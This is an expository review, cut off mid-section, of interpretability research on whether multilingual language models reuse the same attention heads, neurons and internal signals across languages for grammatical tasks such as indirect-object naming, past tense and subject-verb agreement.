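# Shared circuits across languages in multilingual models: what the grammatical evidence shows about shared concepts

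## How researchers compare a model's internal workings across languages

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained to predict text in many languages. It uses the same set of learned numbers to produce English and Spanish, and its training doesn't specify which parts to use for which language. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their output, have often found that languages share many of these parts on grammatical tasks. If a model uses the same parts to make a verb agree with its subject in English and Spanish, does it also represent "cat" the same way in both languages, or store France's capital only once? Answering that requires knowing what the parts are and how researchers decide that two languages share them.

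### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, at each token's position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts out representing the token and its place in the text, then passes through a stack of layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives the description that most circuit research assumes, in which every component reads from the residual stream, does its computation and adds the result back in.

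The components are attention heads and feed-forward layers. An attention head moves information from one position to another, and can draw on every position up to the current one. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, transforms the information at a single position, and its individual units are called neurons. In the unfinished sentence "The keys on the cabinet", the model has to predict a verb at the position of "cabinet", but the verb must agree with "keys", three tokens earlier. Only attention can carry the information that the subject is plural across that distance. A feed-forward layer can then turn that information into a preference for "are".

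After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns these into probabilities. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can split the logits into direct contributions from each component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. They can then measure how much one head directly raises the score for "are" relative to "is".

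*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) gives an unusually clear example of these parts at work in Google's open model Gemma 2B. On English agreement sentences, head 7 in layer 13 adds a signal for the subject's number to the residual stream at the last position. Neuron 2069 in that layer's MLP responds to this signal. Its activation is positive for plural subjects, which raises the logits of "are" and "were", and negative for singular subjects, which raises those of "is" and "has".

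A set of parts like this, together with the connections between them, is a circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give a stricter definition. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges carry one node's output to another. A circuit for a task is the smallest part of that graph that is faithful, meaning that a researcher can disrupt every edge outside it and the model still does the task about as well. GPT-2 small, an English model, has 32,491 such edges, and Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that used 1 to 2 per cent of them while keeping at least 85 per cent of the performance. Few researchers prove that their circuit is the smallest possible, so two teams can report circuits of different sizes for the same task, which complicates comparisons across languages.

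### Activation patching

The main tool for finding these components is activation patching. It needs a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under study, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". It also needs a measure of the model's behaviour, usually the logit difference: here, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the procedure into three runs of the model:

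1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The keys on the cabinet" and saves the output of each component.
2. In the corrupted run, the input is "The key on the cabinet", and the researcher records the logit difference.
3. In the patched run, the input is again "The key on the cabinet", but the researcher overwrites the output of one component with the value saved from the clean run and lets everything after it recompute.

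If the model now leans towards "are", the patched component carries something that matters to the choice. The size of the effect is the recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean run gives a logit difference of +3, so the model prefers "are", and the corrupted run gives −2, so it prefers "is". Patching one head raises the difference from −2 to +1. The recovery score is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.6, so patching that head alone closes three fifths of the gap between the two runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can fall outside that range, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because a patch may overshoot or move the difference in the wrong direction. Some heads consistently work against the right answer. Researchers repeat the patched run for every head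 and plot the scores as a heatmap of layers against heads.

The division in the formula puts recovery on the same scale across languages, even though a model may separate "are" from "is" by ten logits and the equivalent Hindi forms by four. Using logits instead of probabilities makes it easier to detect heads that harm performance. A probability cannot drop below zero, so if the corrupted prompt has already pushed the right answer's probability close to zero, a harmful head can barely lower it further. Zhang and Nanda found one such head in GPT-2 small when they measured the logit difference, but not when they measured probability.

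The results of activation patching depend heavily on which two prompts are compared. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". If the other prompt is the same phrase in Italian, patching locates the components that process the language of the text. If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", it locates those that process the landmark and its location. Patching does not detect components that treat both prompts alike. An experiment that swaps "key" for "keys" can therefore show where the model handles number, but not where it represents what a key is.

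Small differences in experimental design can also look like differences between circuits. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one name, so that the model must supply the other. When they altered the repeated name, patching detected only one of the three heads known to copy the answer into the output, but almost every version of the method found all three when they instead altered the first mentions of both names. Researchers who change the prompt design along with the language could therefore find different heads even if the circuits are the same.

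In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied verb agreement in 29 languages, using one prompt template translated into each language. For languages that inflect their verbs, they used only verbs whose two forms differ just in the last token. Swedish and Chinese verbs have the same present-tense form for every person, so there is no wrong form to compare with the right one, and no logit difference for patching to restore. For comparisons that included such languages, the researchers used a looser measure, the rise in the right form's logit after patching. This measure picks up anything that makes the form more likely in that context, including effects unrelated to inflection, so the two measures are not equivalent.

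### Ablation and path patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping it. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and sees what the model can no longer do. This is less precise than swapping, because an ablated head may have mattered for recognising the prompt's language, the landmark it mentions or the kind of sentence it is, and the damage looks much the same in each case. Zeros can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, causing it to fail at the task even when the head was irrelevant.

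Heimersheim and Nanda warn that restoring a behaviour and breaking it are different tests, and that one result can't be inferred from the other. If a model needs two heads together, restoring only one in a corrupted run achieves nothing, but disrupting only one in a clean run ruins the result. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the behaviour and disrupting one has no effect. Real models have such backups. When researchers disable a head that copies names, another head can partly take over. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in one such case at about 70 per cent, which made the disabled head look less important than it was. To be convincing, a proposed circuit should therefore pass both tests.

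Path patching traces connections between components by letting a change to one component reach only a chosen target, whereas in ordinary patching the change spreads to everything downstream. In Gemma 2B, for instance, a researcher could send the clean output of head 7 in layer 13 only to neuron 2069, and so learn how much of the head's influence on the verb passes through that neuron. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the technique to test claims about any set of paths from input to output. Most users work backwards, finding the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that feed those, and so on until they have accounted for the behaviour.

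### Measuring overlap

One of the two usual ways to compare languages is to correlate their scores. Gidi and colleagues flatten each language's heatmap into a list and compute the Pearson correlation between two lists, which is close to 1 when the same heads score high in both. They drop the plus and minus signs first, because they want to locate the important heads regardless of the direction of their effect. A head that promoted the right verb form in Spanish and suppressed it in Finnish would therefore count towards similarity.

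The other way is to count the important heads that two languages share. For example, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads has 384 heads, and researchers might list the 20 most important for each language. If the lists have 12 heads in common, they contain 28 different heads between them. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads, is then 12/28, or 0.43. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from 384 would share about one head on average (20 × 20 / 384 = 1.04), for an index of about 0.03. The probability of sharing 12 or more by chance is less than one in a trillion.

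Overlap above chance is weak evidence of a shared circuit, because some components are active whatever the model is doing. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, from agreement to capital cities, and every pair of tasks had a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25 for its nodes. A better comparison is with an unrelated task. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this for English and Chinese in *The Same but Different*, checking whether head activity was more similar for one task in two languages than for two different tasks in English.

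An index of 0.43 is hard to interpret without knowing the highest and lowest values to expect. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) reports both for a different kind of component. It studies models that send each token through only a few of many feed-forward sub-networks, called experts, and compares which experts each language uses. Two halves of the data from a single language gave an index of 0.95, Spanish and French 0.741, English and Chinese 0.243, and a random selection 0.011. These values do not carry over to attention heads, so the range for heads has to be measured separately.

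The measured overlap between two circuits also depends on the cut-off for including a component. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the circuits that the mid-sized version of GPT-2 uses to supply the right name and to report an object's colour. Keeping the top 2 per cent of attention heads at each stage of the analysis, they found that the two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78 per cent. They acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap, because the rules for including a component in a circuit are loose.

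Running one task using only another task's circuit is a more direct test than counting shared components. Hanna and colleagues tried this on their nine tasks. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. On a scale where 1 is full performance, the category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task, partly because the category circuit was much larger. Very high and very low overlaps are informative, but overlaps in the middle range, where many cross-language comparisons could fall, are weak evidence on their own.

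### What two languages can share

When researchers report that two languages share a circuit, they may mean any of several things. The easiest to establish is a shared location, meaning that the same heads or neurons matter in both languages. Patching scores and Jaccard indices measure this. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress that localisation identifies which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. They also note that the same part may do quite different things on different sets of inputs.

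Two languages can also share a *procedure*, meaning the same steps in the same order, even if those steps happen in different parts of the model. When Merullo and colleagues repeated their comparison of names and colours in GPT2-XL, the largest version of the model, the ten most important heads for one task did not overlap with the ten for the other. Yet five of the heads from the names task did the same job in the colours task, with four copying a word from the context into the output and one suppressing it. To check for a common procedure, researchers have to look at what each head does, for example at which words it attends to. Gidi and colleagues measured how much each head attended to the pronoun, to the infinitive and to everything else in the prompt.

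A third possibility is a shared *variable*, meaning that the model encodes a property such as "plural subject" in the same form in both languages. The same attention head could follow the same steps in English and Spanish but encode "plural" differently in each. Researchers test for a shared variable by taking the value from a run in one language, inserting it into a run in the other, and checking whether the output changes as it should.

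The last kind of sharing is of *stored content*, the particular things the model has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Merullo and colleagues also traced how mid-sized GPT-2 completes "The capital of France is". Four of the seven heads that fetch the answer also copied names and colours in the other two tasks. But those four made up only a quarter of the capitals circuit, which consisted mostly of early feed-forward layers that build up the representation of "France". The same heads can copy "Mary", "blue" or "Paris", depending on what earlier layers have supplied.

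The kind of information being compared also matters. A grammatical variable, such as number, gender or tense, has a few values that the grammar requires speakers to choose among. In English and Spanish, for example, speakers have to choose between singular and plural nouns in almost every sentence. A lexical concept is the meaning that translation-equivalent words share, such as CAT for "cat" and "chat". There are tens of thousands of lexical concepts, and they often match only loosely between languages. A fact links a subject to an object through a relation, as "capital" links France to Paris. Hanna and colleagues' tasks happen to include all three kinds, with verb agreement for grammar, the diamonds and gems for lexical concepts, and "Tirana, the capital of" for facts.

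Evidence of sharing across languages would look different for grammar, concepts and facts. For grammatical number, it would be a single plural signal that affects the model's choice of both "are" in English and "están" in Spanish. For the concept of a cat, it would be an internal state that the model can express as "cat" in English or "chat" in French. For a fact, it would be one stored association that produces "Rome" when the model is asked for Italy's capital in English and "Roma" when it is asked in Italian. Circuit comparisons across languages have mostly dealt with grammatical features such as number, which is why some readers object that they are only about syntax.

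## Indirect objects and past tense in English and Chinese

English and Chinese share no script and very little vocabulary, so if a model uses the same parts for both, the reason is more likely to be similar grammar than matching words. Zhang and colleagues compared the two languages on two tasks. The first was supplying the indirect object of a sentence, where the grammar is almost the same in both languages. The second was putting a verb in the past tense, where English changes the verb ("walk", "walked") and Chinese does not. If a model's circuits reflect grammar, it should use one circuit for indirect objects in both languages and some extra parts for the past tense in English.

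### Finding the name that occurs once

Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one on 99.3 per cent of prompts, and most of the work falls to 26 of its 144 attention heads. The procedure has three steps:

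1. *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "Susan". They attend to the first one and record that the name is a repeat.
2. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "Susan" and pass on a signal that steers later heads away from both occurrences of the name.
3. *Name mover heads*, also at "to", copy whichever name they attend to into the output. With "Susan" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

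The other heads in the circuit have smaller roles. *Previous token heads* act at the word after the first "Susan" and record that "Susan" came before it. *Induction heads* use that record as a second way to detect the repeat. *Backup name movers* copy the name only when researchers disable the regular ones. *Negative name movers* lower the score of the names they attend to, which works against the right answer on this task.

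Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching, using replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. They then tested whether each head did the job they had assigned to it. For the name movers, they calculated what a head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

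This procedure returns whichever name occurs once, whether or not that name is an indirect object. Merullo and colleagues found that mid-sized GPT-2 uses most of the same heads to report an object's colour, and concluded that part of the circuit is a general routine for choosing among options in the context. Four heads that matter for names were not helping with colours, and when the researchers made those heads behave as they do with names, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. A match between English and Chinese on this task is therefore at least as much evidence about a selection routine as about grammar.

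### The same heads in a multilingual model

Zhang and colleagues built a Chinese version by having ChatGPT translate fifteen sentence templates and the names. Native speakers checked the results. The translations are close but not word for word. In the Chinese example in the paper, the gift comes before the verb, so the prompt ends with "gave" where the English one ends with "to". The names, including the repeated one, stay in the same order.

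The multilingual model was BLOOM-560M, a small open model. It preferred the right name on 100 per cent of the English prompts and 95 per cent of the Chinese ones. The right name was its most likely next token on 96 per cent of the English prompts and 93 per cent of the Chinese ones. This stricter measure can be called the top-answer rate.

To see which heads the model used, Zhang and colleagues applied a method from Ferrando and Voita's *Information Flow Routes* (2024). Unlike patching, it needs no second prompt. It works backwards through the layers from the prediction, scoring how much each component contributed to the residual stream and discarding contributions below a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 50 prompts in each language and counted how often each head scored above the cut-off. The correlation between the English and Chinese counts was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the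 counts for English name prompts and English past-tense prompts.

Part of both correlations comes from heads that are active on almost any prompt. In GPT-2 small, such heads dropped out once Ferrando and Voita subtracted the activity on similar sentences with three different names. Zhang and colleagues made no such subtraction, and they noticed that many of the heads common to the two English tasks were also active in Chinese. The 0.48 correlation partly accounts for such heads, but it's an easy baseline to beat. The past-tense prompts contain no names and have a different layout, while the English and Chinese name prompts are translations of each other. The colours task would have been a harder control, since it relies on many of the same heads as the name task.

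Better evidence comes from what the heads do. Zhang and colleagues traced the circuit in each language by path patching, then ran Wang and colleagues' tests on the heads. For example, they fed the model random token sequences to check that duplicate token heads attend to an earlier copy of any repeated token. Most of the heads had the same function in both languages. The BLOOM circuit is larger than GPT-2's, with eleven name movers in layers 18 to 21, but it contains the same types of head and performs the same steps. The researchers also identified these types of head in Qwen2-0.5B, a small model developed in China and trained with a strong focus on both languages.

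The main finding here is that BLOOM uses the same procedure, in the same heads, for this task in English and Chinese. It could have learned the procedure separately for each language, in different sets of heads.

### What passes between the shared heads

A model can use the same attention head for two languages but give it different information in each. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences with a method that records both which parts of a circuit are connected and what information passes between them.

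How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on a score, which the researchers split into separate channels:

score = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

Here x is the residual stream at the position the head writes to, and y is the residual stream at a position it might read from. The researchers calculate pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, from the head's weights, and σₖ is the strength of each pair. A *signal* is whatever one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The method removes signals, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention to the position in question falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the ones that caused the attention. Repeating this for the components that wrote those signals gives a circuit for a single prompt.

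Even within English, the same head can receive quite different signals. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9) copies the correct name whether it comes first or second in the opening clause. When it comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, that mark would pick out the wrong person, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The signals differ measurably, but the labels are only suggestive because they come from another language model.

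Franco and colleagues then traced 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through two models, the multilingual mGPT and Google's Gemma-2 2B. In both models, most of the same heads and feed-forward layers were active in all four languages, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding. But the researchers found differences between languages when they grouped the circuits by the signals they used. In mGPT, the circuits divided first by whether the right name came first or second, with all four languages mixed together, and only then by language. In Gemma-2 2B, they divided by language, and the order of the names made no clear difference. So mGPT has some signals that work across languages and some that are specific to one language, while Gemma-2 2B shows more separation between languages.

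Circuits also tended to differ more between languages that are less closely related. For each pair of languages, the researchers calculated the average distance between the circuits for matching prompts, defined as one minus the Jaccard index for their signals. They compared this with distances from URIEL+, a database of language features. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 with syntactic distance and 0.88 with genetic distance (distance on the family tree of languages). In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

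Four languages make only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The choice of languages also makes a high correlation easy to get. Three pairs match English with a Romance language and the other three match two Romance languages, so a model that only treated English differently from the rest would produce a similar correlation. The prompts also differ in wording. The Spanish ones contain an extra pronoun before the verb ("le dio una bebida a"), and the French ones use a two-word past tense ("a donné"). Franco and colleagues found that changes in wording alone split circuits into separate groups in Pythia-160M, a model trained on English, so some of the distance between the Spanish and English circuits could come from the particular sentences used. It is still true that using the same heads doesn't guarantee using the same signals, but nobody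 has yet run this analysis on English and Chinese, where the signals might differ more.

### Two models that never shared a language

BLOOM was trained on English and Chinese together, so its shared circuit might result from joint training. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with a distilled version of CPM, a Chinese-only model. The two have the same architecture and number of parameters but were trained on entirely different text. CPM is weaker at the task. It prefers the right name on 84.5 per cent of prompts, against 99.5 per cent for GPT-2, and gives it as the top answer on 57.5 per cent, against 97.5 per cent.

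CPM nevertheless goes through nearly the same steps. It has duplicate token heads (1.8 and 4.2), induction heads (4.1 and 5.5), an S-inhibition head (7.0) and name movers (8.9, 9.10 and 11.7). When the researchers removed head 7.0, the name movers stopped favouring the right name and promoted both, as expected if that head steers them away from the repeated name. GPT-2's name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the heatmaps of the two models look quite different. This is expected because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and nothing in separate training makes two models put a function in the same place.

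The clearest difference is in the heads that lower a name's score. GPT-2's negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, reduce the right name's lead. CPM has no such heads. Its head 11.2, which Zhang and colleagues call a copy suppression head, helps by lowering the score of the repeated name. It takes its information directly from the duplicate token heads instead of through the S-inhibition head.

Models trained on English show both patterns, so this may not be a difference between English and Chinese. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that GPT-2's head 10.7 does mainly one thing on all kinds of text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, the early layers raise the score of a second "love", and the head lowers it again. This behaviour accounts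 for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary text. In the names task, the name movers have already promoted "Mary" by the time the head acts, so the head suppresses "Mary". GPT-2's negative name movers and CPM's head 11.2 may therefore be doing the same thing to different names.

Such heads help in the Pythia models, which were trained mostly on English. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found copy suppression heads that lower the wrong name's score and, like CPM's, do not rely on the S-inhibition heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes such heads in three sizes of Pythia. In the smallest, the head gives 93 per cent of its attention to the second occurrence of the repeated name. GPT-2 medium also has a head that demotes the repeated name, and Merullo and colleagues found that it contributed more to the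 right answer than any other head. The contrast between GPT-2 small and CPM is therefore more likely to come from chance differences between individual models than from language.

Models learn this procedure readily, which makes it less surprising that GPT-2 and CPM both arrived at it. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training. Once the procedure had formed, it stayed the same, even though individual heads changed roles and, in the smallest of these models, one name mover lost its function partway through training. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a one-layer model with two heads can learn a symbolic version of the task perfectly. The task seems to have one easy solution that most models learn, and since GPT-2 and CPM learned it without a common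 language, the shared procedure can't by itself be a sign of shared concepts.

### The past tense

For the past tense, Zhang and colleagues used prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which should lead to "walked". To answer correctly, the model must copy the verb from the prompt and inflect it. The Chinese prompts have the same layout, but the verb doesn't change, so the model only has to copy it.

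The researchers used 62 regular English verbs and their Chinese translations. They switched from BLOOM to Qwen2-0.5B because BLOOM's top-answer rate in Chinese was only 12.9 per cent. Qwen2's rate was about 26 per cent, which is still low. In English, Qwen2 ranked the past form above the present on about 97 per cent of prompts, with a top-answer rate of 58 per cent.

With no second verb form in Chinese, the researchers could not calculate a corresponding accuracy or use path patching there, so they traced the circuit on English prompts and then examined the same components in both languages. Many early heads were active in both. In layers 19 and 20, several heads were active in English but almost none in Chinese. The researchers then removed three groups of components, setting the output of the heads to zero:

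| Components removed | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Copy heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 | Past form falls 142 places in the model's ranking of tokens, present form falls 221 | Verb falls 202 places |
| Past-tense heads 19.4 and 19.5 | Past form barely moves, present form rises 83 places | Verb rises about 5 places |
| Feed-forward layers from layer 20 onwards | Accuracy falls from 97.44 to 47.44 per cent, top-answer rate from 58.06 to 17.74 | Top-answer rate falls from 25.08 to 24.19 per cent |

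The copy heads matter in both languages. Besides the verb in the prompt, they promote its other forms, similarly spelled words, and even synonyms and antonyms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this circuit does not fully separate the verb's meaning from its tense.

The past-tense heads do almost nothing to promote the particular verb. In English, they mainly suppress present-tense forms, which is why "walk" rises in the ranking when they are removed. The tokens they promote most include "was", "were" and unrelated past-tense verbs, but also Chinese verbs with 了, a marker of completed action. They promote past-tense words even when the prompt is Chinese. Yet head 19.4 is frequently active on English prompts but not on Chinese ones, and removing both heads doesn't hurt performance in Chinese. The heads seem to write a signal for the past that covers both languages, but that the model needs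 for this task only in English. Franco and colleagues found the reverse, with languages sharing the heads but not all of the signals. The evidence for a shared signal here is indirect, because a list of promoted tokens doesn't show whether the model ever uses the Chinese part of the signal.

Removing the late feed-forward layers has the most striking effect, reducing English accuracy to 47 per cent, about what the model would get by choosing between "walk" and "walked" at random. The model still largely predicts the right verb. In the researchers' example, "visited" drops one place in the model's ranking, while other forms such as "visit" and "visits" move up, along with two Chinese words for "visit". The late layers thus appear to select the right form of a verb that the copy heads have already supplied. The Chinese words suggest that the copy heads work with something broader than an English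 word, though one example can't establish that.

The Chinese half of the comparison is weaker. The baseline figures vary slightly between passages: English accuracy before ablation is given as both 96.77 and 97.44 per cent, and the Chinese top-answer rate as both 25.81 and 25.08. These discrepancies don't affect the conclusion, but it rests on little data. Of the 62 verbs, the model's top answer in Chinese was correct for 16 before ablation (25.81 per cent) and 15 after (24.19 per cent). In English, the number fell from 36 to 11. The model was already getting about three quarters of the Chinese prompts wrong, and the top-answer rate can't show whether ablation made those answers worse. Average ranks, which the researchers reported for the ablated heads, would have been more informative for the feed-forward layers too.

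The experiment also cannot show whether the extra English components handle English in general or inflection specifically, because the Chinese prompts differ from the English ones both in language and in requiring no change to the verb. English verbs like "put" and "cut", which look the same in the present and the past, would help to distinguish these possibilities. Removing the late feed-forward layers should do little harm to performance on "Yesterday I also cut" if those layers handle inflection, but as much harm as it does on "walked" if they handle English in general. Zhang and colleagues kept only verbs with regular endings, so they could not make this comparison.

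## Subject-verb agreement, from two languages to twenty-nine

Subject-verb agreement is a cleaner test than the past tense of whether a model's circuits depend on inflection or on the language itself. Most Spanish verb forms differ by person and number, Swedish verbs have one present-tense form for every subject, and English verbs (apart from "to be") change only in the third person singular, as in "she speaks". If the circuits depend on inflection, the English circuit should resemble the Spanish one more when the verb takes "-s" than when it doesn't.

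Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) provided the first causal evidence in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, a study of English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They patched one neuron at a time, using sentences that differed in the subject's number, and compared the 30 most influential neurons for each language. Languages shared significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance in XGLM, which predicts the next token, but mostly not in multilingual BERT, which fills in blanks. Even in XGLM, most agreement neurons were specific to one language. Vocabulary may also explain part of the overlap, which was greatest for English and French, two languages with many words in common.

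### A number signal in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied both where the components are and what passes between them. They chose Gemma 2B partly because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens includes many whole words from languages other than English. They paired prompts with singular and plural subjects. In one English pair, "The executive that embarrassed the manager" should be followed by "has", and "The executives that embarrassed the manager" by "have". In a Spanish pair, "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer") should be followed by "era" ("was"), and "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante" by "eran" ("were").

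In both languages, patching revealed the same route from subject to verb:

1. In the early layers, the subject's number sits at the position of the noun. Patching there changes the verb the model predicts. By the middle layers, some of the information has spread to "that" and to the verb after it.
2. In layer 13, attention carries the information to the last position. Head 7 has the largest effect. It attends broadly to the sentence instead of picking out the subject. Head 4 in layer 17 does focus on the subject and also helps, while head 7 in layer 17 works against the right verb.
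3. The feed-forward layers at the last position turn the information into a preference for one verb form. In English, layer 13 contributes most, and nearly all of its contribution comes from neuron 2069.

The sign of this neuron's activation decides between singular and plural. In many networks a neuron can barely go below zero, but Gemma's feed-forward layers multiply two quantities:

activation = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

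Here x is the residual stream, w_gate and w_in are two sets of the neuron's weights, and g is a function whose output is positive or close to zero. The first factor mainly controls how strongly the neuron responds. The second can be positive or negative, and so can the product. Ferrando and Costa-jussà multiplied the output of head 7 by w_in and found that its contribution to the second factor changes sign with the subject's number. The neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so when the activation changes sign, support for "are" becomes support for "is".

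The researchers then ran principal component analysis on the head's outputs to find the direction in which those vectors vary most. This direction, the first principal component (PC1), separated singular from plural subjects in both languages. The head therefore seems to encode number along a single line, with singular at one end and plural at the other.

Neuron 2069 doesn't have the same effect in every language, though. For singular subjects, the tokens it promotes most include English singular verbs but also some plural verbs, such as Italian "sembrano" ("they seem") and Spanish "continúan" ("they continue"). It does promote the correct forms of the Spanish verbs in the test, but those were all forms of "to be" and "have".

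Later neurons may correct this. The feed-forward layer in layer 17, the model's last, contributes much more in Spanish than in English. Its neuron 1138 responds only to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and French. These include "sembrano" and "continúan", so when the subject is plural, neuron 1138 raises their scores while neuron 2069 lowers them. The model uses the same number signal in English and Spanish, but the neurons that convert it into words contribute different amounts in each language.

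### Steering Spanish verbs with an English direction

A head can separate singular from plural in two languages and still use a different direction for each. To find out whether the direction was the same, Ferrando and Costa-jussà calculated PC1 from 50 English examples and added it to the output of head 7 at the last position of Spanish sentences:

new output = old output ± α × PC1 (English)

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. Adding the English direction to Spanish sentences with singular subjects made plural verbs more likely than singular ones on average. Subtracting it from sentences with plural subjects made singular verbs more likely than plural ones.

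Steering hardly changed the rest of the prediction. In the example that Ferrando and Costa-jussà give, the ten likeliest next tokens before steering included "era", "es" and "fue", which are singular forms of "to be". After steering, the plurals "son" and "eran" replaced them, while common words such as "de", "en" and "y" stayed on the list. Steering that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to swap singular verbs for plural ones and leave prepositions alone.

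This is much better evidence than an overlap score because it shows that the two languages share a variable, not just a location. The researchers identified the direction without using any Spanish, yet the later layers responded to it in Spanish as a signal of number. The test covers the last part of the process, from the head to the verb. It doesn't show whether the model uses the same parts in both languages to determine that "executives" and "ingenieros" are plural.

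The patching results are harder to compare between the two languages. In the Spanish example, the article, the noun and the verb "ayudaron" all mark the plural, while in English only the noun does, so the model can get the subject's number from more words in Spanish. This doesn't affect the steering test, because the researchers intervened after the head had collected that information.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the same arrangement in two related models. The main head is head 6 in layer 22 of Gemma 7B and head 3 in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. In both, the first principal component of the head's output separates singular from plural. When they repeated the steering test in Gemma 2 2B, the effect was weaker. Steering made the model prefer singular verbs for plural subjects, but for singular subjects it only reduced the preference for the correct verb. They caution that all three models belong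 to one family, and that a direction common to English and Spanish may not extend to less closely related languages.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, ran a related test on 17 languages in a 1.7-billion-parameter version of XGLM, using a different kind of direction. For each language, Rahbar trained a simple classifier to tell sentences with correct agreement from sentences with an agreement error, and used the direction it learned. Rahbar then added one language's direction while the model processed another language, and measured how much this increased the model's preference for the correct sentence. As a control, Rahbar also added random directions of the same size, a test that Ferrando and Costa-jussà don't report.

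Directions from other languages beat the random ones in 223 of 272 combinations. On average, they increased the probability of the correct sentence relative to the incorrect one about 17 times more than random directions did (2.85 nats, the logarithmic unit Rahbar uses). A language's own direction had an advantage of 6.21 nats, so the effect carried over between languages at less than half its strength, measured in nats.

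It is less clear what carried over. In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the classifier did no better than guessing on its own language, but the directions from these languages still beat random ones when applied to others. Since these directions failed to identify agreement errors in their own languages, their effect on other languages probably doesn't come from agreement alone. Rahbar's experiment shows that the Gemma result is not isolated, but the number direction in Gemma is much better understood.

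### Twenty-nine languages and one prompt

Gidi and colleagues examined far more languages in less depth. They began with 34 and kept 29. Of these, 24 inflect their verbs for the subject, four don't (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish), and English does so only partly. They tested six models from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama (two versions), Mistral and Qwen.

The English prompt reads "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: He", and the model should continue with "speaks". The researchers compared four pairs of subjects, patching each pair in both directions: "I" with "you" (singular), "I" with "he", "we" with "they", and "he" with "they". English verbs change form only between "I" and "he" and between "he" and "they".

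Gidi and colleagues filtered their prompts in two steps. They first kept only verbs whose two forms differ only in the last token. Spanish "meter" ("to put") passes because the tokenizer splits "meto" into "met" and "o", and "metes" into "met" and "es". The prompt can then end in "Yo met", and the model only has to supply the ending. "Conocer" ("to know") fails because "conozco" splits into three tokens and "conoces" into two. They then removed every prompt that the model got wrong. They included a language for a given model if at least 50 prompts remained, and they patched 50 for each comparison.

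They scored each head in two ways. *Target-logit recovery* is the rise in the right form's logit when the researcher patches that head:

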